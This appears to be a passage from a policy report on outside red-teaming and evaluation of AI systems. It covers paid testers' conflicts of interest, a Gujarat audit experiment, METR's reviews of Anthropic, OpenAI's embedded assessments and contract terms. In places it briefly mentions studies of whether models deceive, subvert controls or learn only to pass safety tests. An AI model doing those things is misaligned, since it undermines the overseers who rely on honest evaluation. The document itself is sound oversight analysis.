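If developers silently fixed half of the 154, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. To reach nine in ten, they would have to have silently fixed about 136 of the 154. That is possible, but it would mean that companies which publish long safety documents nearly always left out evidence in their own favour. The more cautious conclusion is that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has acted, which is in itself a serious problem for anyone relying on the tests.

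The study also cannot show how often developers act on findings from testers they hire, because it used published reports and the results of paid engagements usually go to the client. A developer that has paid for a red team before launch may be more willing to act than one reading an academic's criticism afterwards. OpenAI strengthened DALL·E's defences after outside testers found the "visual synonyms", and it disclosed the change publicly. But developers can choose which successes to publicise, so such examples don't establish how often they act on findings.

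Documentation does not prove that a repair worked, either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in GPT-5.5's protection against cyber misuse. OpenAI said its external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the fix because it was unable to test the final configuration properly. The lack of verification matters because a repair may stop the original attack but not a variation on it, as with the photographed note.

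Policymakers mostly did not act on the findings either. The Belfer Center study documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action. Policymaking is slow, so a finding published in the summer of 2026 had little time to influence a law. Even so, a developer that ignored a published warning had little reason to expect a government to intervene.

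The researchers also compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American practice in three of these industries shows what such arrangements can look like:

- **Drugs:** Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration give a company a written list of problems. If the company replies within 15 business days, the agency generally considers the reply before deciding whether to issue a public warning letter. It can return to check the repairs.
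- **Transport:** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to change anything. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.
- **Finance:** The board that inspects auditors of public companies keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, they stay private.

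The comparison is slightly unfair to AI evaluators, because most of these bodies are regulators with legal powers, while a university laboratory that attacks a chatbot can report what it finds but cannot order changes. It is also easier to establish that food is contaminated than that an image generator is unsafe. The transport board is the most useful model because it cannot give orders either. Developers could be required to respond to serious findings without having to accept them.

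Requiring developers to respond to findings would be better than requiring them to fix everything, because testers and automated judges make mistakes. A developer should be able to reply that a finding is wrong or that the fix would block too many harmless requests. The financial arrangement also suggests protecting security by keeping the details of a finding private until the developer has had time to fix it.

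Even without a law, customers can use a testing contract to require the developer of a voice or image product to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date. The contract can also reserve part of the budget for the original testers to attack the repaired version.

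## Does being paid by the developer affect the results?

If a developer reserves part of the budget for a retest, the testers have a reason to stay on good terms, since they could lose that money if their first report annoys the developer. This can affect the results even if nobody lies. Testers decide how long to pursue a lead, whether a borderline answer counts as harmful and which findings go in the summary, and a tester who hopes for more work may consistently make these decisions in the developer's favor.

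There is very little direct evidence on how often AI testers do this. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India.

### How a conflict of interest could act

Payment is only one source of influence on the results. Some influences can make findings wrong, while others leave each finding accurate but limit what testers look for or what readers learn.

| Source of influence | How it could act | Likely effect |
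|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the tester | Lenient firms get more work | Distorts findings |
| The developer sets the scope | Testers never try the riskiest feature | Limits what testers look for |
| The developer grants access | A short test misses a weakness, or fear of losing access softens criticism | Mostly limits what testers look for, but can distort findings |
| The developer renews the contract | Testers rate borderline results as mild | Distorts findings |
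| The developer controls publication | Readers see only part of the evidence | Limits what readers learn |
| The tester sells safeguards | The tester exaggerates problems that its product solves | Distorts findings towards alarm |
| The tester holds shares in the developer, or hopes it will buy the firm | The tester avoids embarrassing it | Distorts findings towards reassurance |
| Staff move between the two | Testers share the developer's assumptions or avoid offending a future employer | Can do both |

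The developer's choice of tester can skew results even if every tester is honest. Suppose five firms would report failure rates of 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16% for the same image generator because they use different prompts and thresholds. If the developer tries each firm once and keeps the one with the lowest figure, later reports will tend to show a failure rate below the five-firm average of 10%.

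Testers can also make a model look safer or more dangerous without stating anything false, by choosing which answers to count. In Appen's tests, counting "mildly harmful" answers more than doubled the success rate of attacks on GPT-5. A tester who wanted to please OpenAI could have left those answers out, and one who wanted to sell it a filter could have included them. Enkrypt AI sells safety software, which is a good reason to check its alarming figures for Mistral's models but doesn't make them wrong.

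If a report lists what the testers tried, a reader can detect a narrow scope more easily than a biased judgement. The reader can see from the list that nobody tested video, for example. But to find out whether the testers scored the pictures too leniently, someone has to look at the pictures again.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, though the safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

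*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment to change this. Factories under the existing system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

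The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot, so the factory could not shop around for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
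- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter received 35,000.

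Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories as just under the limit, where a reading looks compliant without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

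Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the engineers found that 56% were. About 29% of readings were therefore falsely reported as compliant. Under the new system, about 5% were falsely reported, a drop of roughly 80%.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully at factories that had not chosen or paid them, so a different set of auditors does not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems.

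The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Honest reports put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

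The new system did not end false reporting. 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, for example, a factory could have bribed its randomly assigned auditor.

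There is weaker evidence of the same problem in credit ratings, where the company that issues debt often pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. That is what one would expect if the prospect of future fees affected judgement, though the study was not an experiment.

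### What carries over to AI

The client chooses and pays a red team and receives its report, just as clients did with the old auditors in Gujarat. But the two cases differ in several ways, not all of which favour AI testers.

The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second tester can likewise repeat a reported jailbreak, or rerun a bias audit with the same photographs. A tester's report of finding nothing is much harder to check. If one firm fails to get a forbidden picture out of an image generator and another succeeds a month later, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or less inventive.

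For the largest risks from frontier models, testers don't agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, which would make it hard to show that either had given in to pressure from the developer.

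An idea from economic theory partly addresses this problem. Duflo and colleagues describe a proposal by Rahman in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A developer could do this by planting a known flaw in a test version of its product. This would catch a lazy tester or one who withheld bad news, but it would not show whether a diligent tester had missed flaws that nobody knew about.

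The client's aim may matter more than who pays. The factories in Gujarat were buying a document that would keep the regulator away. Developers often want to find a flaw before their users do, so a tester who overlooks problems wastes their money. Payment is least worrying in a private test of an unfinished voice assistant, when the engineers still have time to fix it. It is more worrying when the developer plans to quote the result in a launch announcement or show it to a regulator. One contract can cover both kinds of test, so testers who began as useful critics may later be under pressure to provide reassurance.

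Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters. Most red-team reports don't go to anyone with that power, so even honest testing might not make products safer.

Removing the fee does not guarantee a good inspection either. The New York City officials who checked employers' bias audits did not depend on those employers for business, yet they found far fewer problems than the State Comptroller's staff did.

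### Two arguments for trusting paid testers

OpenAI argues for outside testers by comparing them with a developer's own staff, who depend on the developer for their salaries and often own shares in it. An outside firm usually has other clients, so Ahmad and colleagues present outside testing as a way to reduce conflicts of interest. This is a good reason to use outsiders as well as employees, but it doesn't show that the remaining conflict is small, especially for a firm that gets most of its income from two or three developers.

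The other argument is that testers have reputations to protect. If a firm declares an image editor safe and users soon start making fake nude images of strangers with it, the firm should find it harder to sell its next report.

In Gujarat, however, Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor known for leniency could expect more business, because the factories wanted leniency. Strict testers benefit from their reputation only if customers value strictness and people can find out who missed a problem. After the Grok scandal, outsiders did not know whether xAI had used an outside red team, so no testing firm's reputation could suffer.

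The form of payment can also change the incentive. Contestants in Gray Swan's Arena win prize money from developers by breaking the models, so they have a strong incentive to find failures, but they may exaggerate how serious those failures are.

### OpenAI and the mathematics test

There seems to be no experiment like the one in Gujarat for AI testers, and no large comparison that separates the effect of payment from differences in skill, access and method. There are only individual cases, most of which concern frontier models in general.

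One of the best documented cases involves FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch AI, a research group, released it in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch did not say so, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding at about the same time.

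In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open about its partnership with OpenAI. It said their agreement had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material it had.

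When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, much lower than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had funded it.

The case is therefore good evidence that a developer's contract can limit what an evaluator tells the public. There is no sign that the money distorted Epoch's scoring. OpenAI's access to the problems was a separate weakness because, even with an honest evaluator, readers had to trust a verbal promise not to train on them.

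### When a testing firm is for sale

A tester can also have a conflict of interest over a company that has never been its client, if it hopes that company will buy it. That hope is realistic. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software lets companies attack their own AI applications automatically. Security vendors have also bought firms that sold automated red teaming. F5 bought CalypsoAI in 2025, and Zscaler bought SPLX later that year.

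Since OpenAI bought Promptfoo, any company that uses the software to choose between OpenAI's models and a rival's depends on a tool that one of the competitors owns. OpenAI could neglect attacks that work especially well on its own models, or be slow to add them. Customers have some protection because Promptfoo's core tool is open source, so they can read the code, add their own attacks and compare the results with another tool's. A closed testing service would be harder to check after a similar purchase.

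The purchases by security vendors create the opposite incentive. A vendor that sells both attacks and filters earns more if its attacks reveal problems that its filters can stop. Customers can address this fairly easily by having someone else retest the product after they install the filter.

It is harder to know what happens before a sale. The founders of a small testing firm may prefer not to publish something embarrassing about a possible buyer, or they may equally want to publish it because a spectacular jailbreak is good advertising. There is no public evidence that any of the three purchases changed a test result.

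### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work is useful for answering this question because payment is mostly absent while the other sources of influence remain. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use.

Access seems to shape what METR examines. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and developers were partners in 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download, so METR could study them without asking permission.

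In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" in February to "low".

In METR's October response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders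 would suppose.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. An evaluator can evidently publish severe criticism of a developer it depends on for access, even when that developer holds a veto.

There have been other such cases. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

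These reviews are evidence against the claim that evaluators who rely on developers never criticise them. They are weaker evidence about how often developers suppress criticism, because the public might never hear of a review that a developer vetoed. A sceptic could also point out that both autumn reviews agreed with Anthropic on the main question. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders can't tell without an agreed way to measure the risk.

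Control over publication had a much clearer effect on a companion study. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since competitors would read the report.

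METR listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know roughly how much they can't see. But because readers can't check that evidence themselves, they have to take the conclusions on trust, which makes METR's independence more important.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs funders and staff, and these became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every frontier developer give embedded outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example.

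*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes.

Some of the ties were personal. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also left the company for METR. AI companies and safety officials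 told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

Gyges (2026) makes a longer case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The free tokens METR receives are worth a lot of money, even if it would never sell them. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes there is no proof.

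METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Disclosing these ties helps readers decide how closely to check a report, but it doesn't remove the ties.

The accusations imply opposite biases. An evaluator whose friends and funders worry about AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while one whose friends work at Anthropic might play it down. The October review could support either suspicion, since METR agreed that the risk was low but said that Anthropic had not shown it properly. An evaluator's connections are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular finding is wrong, or in which direction.

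Embedded assessments make the social pressure on auditors worse. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. Embedded auditors therefore form these friendships through the same conversations that help them understand the company.

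## Which arrangements make testers more independent?

A contract can settle who pays testers, what they may see and who can cut parts of their report, though it can't stop them from becoming friends with the people they assess. Evaluators have begun to agree on these terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped write the standard, describes its compliance under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

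In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for more when evaluators work on a developer's premises. The standard, the letter and the contracts described below concern the safety of AI models in general, but most of the terms would also suit a contract to test an image editor or a voice assistant.

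### What each contract term does

**Payment.** The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, so a developer can't buy a good result outright. But a tester might still soften a report in the hope of another contract, so some evaluators refuse fees and rely on donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which. A commercial firm that tests voice assistants can hardly work for free, but its customer can pay the whole fee in advance, including for a retest, so the firm doesn't risk losing any of it by writing a harsh first report.

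**Choice of staff.** A developer that lets outsiders into its offices has good reason to check them for security risks, but a right to approve the evaluator's staff also lets it turn away a known critic. The contract can limit the grounds for refusal and let the evaluator publish how many people the developer refused.

The evaluator also has to screen its own staff. Under AEF-1, it reports whether any of them work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses anyone who has just left such a job, has just finished consulting or is considering an offer. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer on the form was still "No". The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Covering a longer period would be easy if evaluators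 only had to disclose recent ties. Banning everyone with such ties could exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because they learned about them at the developers.

AEF-1 also forbids the developer to control the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman finds no explicit ban on control by a competitor, only a duty to disclose a competitor's shareholding. A competitor that secretly wanted bad results could damage a report as much as a developer that wanted good ones.

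**Access.** The letter calls for testers to have the same systems, data and tools that a developer's senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, and private conversations with employees. Broad access makes it harder for a developer to steer testers away from a weakness, but it increases the risk of leaks and takes up staff time. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the finished product and another without filters or safety training. SecureBio says in its public report if it thinks its access was too limited to judge a risk properly.

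An evaluator with editorial control has the final word on its conclusions, so the developer can't change "we found no adequate evidence" to "we found no problems". The developer also can't correct what it regards as a mistake, but it can still send comments before publication, and a contract could let it publish a reply alongside the report.

**Redaction.** The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but does not let them hide poor performance.

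It also matters whether facts are disclosed or withheld by default. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. A company could keep a fact secret by not approving it. Under a redaction right, a fact stays in the report unless the company objects, which seems better for readers. The company then has to read the draft carefully, or it may miss a detail that a competitor could use.

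**Disclosure of limits.** An evaluator that has to leave evidence out can still tell readers that it did so and whether this weakened its conclusions. METR had the right to do this in its November assessment, although it found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. This protection is probably the easiest to grant. Without it, readers can't tell whether a report had little evidence to begin with or the developer cut much of it.

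If the team under assessment also settles every dispute about access, it can block awkward questions. An appeal to the developer's board gives the evaluator another chance. But a two-week appeal would use up a third of a six-week project, so the contract should set a deadline for the board's answer.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors.

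Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether anyone would notice. Both have published the main terms of their agreements, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details of Apollo Research's agreement.

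| Term | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
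| What it may say about its limits | Which access requests OpenAI refused; whether restrictions affected the conclusions | Which questions it couldn't assess; how redactions affected the conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No results on internal-only models | Nothing based on employees' remarks unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently |

Transluce is more independent because it accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI still has influence because it approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce also hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms the two sides haven't settled. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has no remedy for this kind of pressure, in which the prospect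 of future access affects a current evaluation.

Transluce controls what its report says, but the ban on results from internal-only models is a serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its release. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could not publish the result. A redaction at least leaves a gap that the evaluator can point to, but this rule excludes a whole class of findings in advance. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for the rule, since competitors would learn what is coming from results on an unreleased model.

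The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company will see the evidence even if the public doesn't. In this respect the agreement goes further than the Illinois audit rules, which entitle the state's Attorney General only to a redacted copy. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. But the committee can't replace a regulator, because it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

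Apollo Research's rule about employees' remarks has a reasonable purpose, since a casual comment may be wrong and staff may talk more freely if they know their comments won't appear in a report. But the rule could also keep an engineer's well-founded warning from the public. Apollo Research may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still won't know what the engineer said.

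This right to explain the conditions of the work is the best feature of both agreements. Apollo Research calls it "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. The right makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a broad one, though it can't make up for missing evidence. A company that commissions tests of an image generator could grant the same right without revealing anything about how the generator works.

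Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls the firm or that either connection has affected its work. Both connections are still relevant to readers, and findings that someone else can reproduce deserve more weight.

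### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics make the same point about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

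Apollo Research can talk to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who has to go through management first may also decide to say nothing, which makes this restriction more worrying than the lack of access to Slack. Slack contains a lot of private and irrelevant material, so a developer could reasonably want to limit access to it.

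OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and could use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to particular safety claims.

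That is a sensible design for a first pilot, because an evaluator with a clear question and the right records may learn more in six weeks than one with open-ended access. But it isn't what Altman promised, and the lack of a standard is a weak excuse, because the Forum's letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier. Mowshowitz is pleased that the assessments are happening at all, but he also concludes that they don't meet the pledge.

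The evaluators have also lowered their demands. In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing required the same access as an employee has. By November it had accepted much less. That may have been the right choice, since refusing would have left the public with no assessment. It also shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position is when only the developer can grant access. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

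### Separating the payer from the tester

Even with better contract terms, the developer still chooses the evaluator. Several proposals would change that, or at least make evaluators less dependent on any one developer's money.

**A pooled fund** would collect money from many developers and use it to pay testers. If a testing firm gets 40% of its income from one developer, a harsh report could cost it that 40%. If the firm instead worked for a fund to which ten developers contributed equally, a developer that left over the report would take away only a tenth of the money. In its letter, the Forum asks for funding with this effect, so that evaluators can rely on it even after unflattering findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide funding and accreditation.

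The main objection is that developers might control the fund together. Ten companies that all dislike strict testing could choose a lenient director as easily as one company could choose a lenient tester. The fund would therefore need a governing board on which developers don't hold a majority, and contributions that companies couldn't withhold after a bad report. Compulsory contributions would probably require a law. A developer could also pay its share and still refuse to give testers access to its systems, which the fund can't provide.

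**Assigning testers** to developers would prevent developers from choosing a lenient firm. In Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, one of several changes that together greatly reduced false reports. A clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes could assign testers to AI developers, because it would already have identified qualified evaluators. Licensing alone would not be enough, because a developer that can hire any licensed firm can still pick the most lenient one.

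Testers aren't interchangeable, however. A firm that excels at typed jailbreaks may know nothing about Nigerian accents or video. The assigning body would have to identify the firms suited to each product, then choose among them at random. In a narrow field there may be only two or three, so a developer could guess which firms might be assigned and try to keep all of them happy. Random assignment would work better for bias audits of image generators, where more firms could follow the same procedure.

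**Government institutes** need no fee from the developer. Their main weakness is that many still need the developer's permission, and a government can also put pressure on its own institute. Draft EU rules on official evaluations of general-purpose models would address the need for permission. The European Commission could get a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, according to an April 2026 comment by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

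The institute called this a meaningful step, partly because clear rules would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access. It would also give officials a right to the access Altman offered evaluators voluntarily. It would help less with concerns about a small company's face-swapping app, which may not count as a general-purpose model.

Brundage and colleagues proposed **deeper audits** in January 2026. Outsiders would have secure access to non-public information, which they would use to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to judge the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit would cover more than the products on sale. They argue that publishing more documents isn't enough, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them, so the public would have to rely on somebody who had seen them.

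In the Grok case, for example, a deep audit might let an auditor find out from internal records whether testers had ever tried the undressing request and what managers did about the result. But a deep audit doesn't by itself change who pays the auditor, and auditors who spend months inside a company are also the most likely to form the friendships that Chiodo and Edwards worry about. The proposal therefore works best with one of the other three, such as having a clearinghouse assign and pay the auditor.

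Any of these schemes could test the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. If a clearinghouse adopted the current focus on catastrophic risks, an independent tester might check thoroughly whether a model helps with biological weapons but never test what it does with a photograph of a classmate.

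### Testing without a contract

Unaffiliated testers avoid most of these conflicts because they don't need the developer's money or approval, but they also get the least access and protection. A developer's terms of use may prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, and researchers who try anyway can lose their accounts or face legal claims.

Speakers at the Stanford HAI workshop wanted safe harbours, under which a developer would agree not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The usual conditions are that testers do no more than they need to prove the flaw, respect other people's privacy and report what they find.

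Developers can fairly object that someone who wants a forbidden picture could claim to be a researcher. The conditions help distinguish the two, because a person who made one attempt, kept careful notes and reported the flaw the same day looks very different from one who made 400 pictures and reported nothing. A developer could also ask researchers to register an account for testing, though it would then know which users to watch.

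A developer's promise has limits that matter especially for images and voices. It doesn't bind a prosecutor, so it can't protect someone who generates an illegal image. It also doesn't bind the person in a photograph or the owner of a copied voice.

**Coordinated disclosure** is the usual next step in computer security. The tester reports a flaw privately, the developer gets a fixed time to repair it, and the tester then publishes. Longpre and colleagues want to adapt this to AI through standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a way to pass a report to every company affected by the flaw. Passing reports on would be useful for multimodal systems because a method of hiding text in a picture may work on three developers' models and on dozens of apps built with them, and one student can't be expected to work out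 whom to contact about each one.

Contracted testers also face the question of when to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix findings before publication. This delay protects users if the flaw is obscure and the fix is quick. But it puts people at risk if the flaw is already being exploited, as it was with Grok, because potential victims don't know to take their photographs down. In that case the tester could immediately warn the public about what the product does and withhold only the exact method. Either way, the delay needs a deadline, because otherwise the developer could block publication by never finishing the repair.

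### Keeping the tests private

Evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from the developer. Otherwise readers have to trust, as with FrontierMath, that the developer hasn't trained its model on them.

SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it doesn't share with any outside body, and it regularly compares models' results on these tasks with those on the rest. It withholds the answers to its other private tasks from developers and reports only summary scores, so that developers can't see which tasks a model failed. It also puts "canary strings" in its tests, which are distinctive sequences of characters that make leaks easier to detect.

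The same method would work for an image generator. Suppose a tester writes 400 forbidden requests, splits them at random into two sets of 200 and shows the developer only one set. After the developer's repair, the system blocks 190 of the requests the developer saw (95%) and 160 of the others (80%). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 21 percentage points. Because the split was random, the unseen requests are unlikely to be that much harder, so the developer has evidently fixed some of the examples without fixing the weakness behind them.

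A private test set doesn't stay private for long if the tester sends it to the developer's servers, where the company may log every request. Embedded evaluators who use the developer's devices have the same problem. A contract can forbid the developer to read those logs or train on them, but evaluators have few ways to check, so they should write new requests for each important test. If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the test privately.

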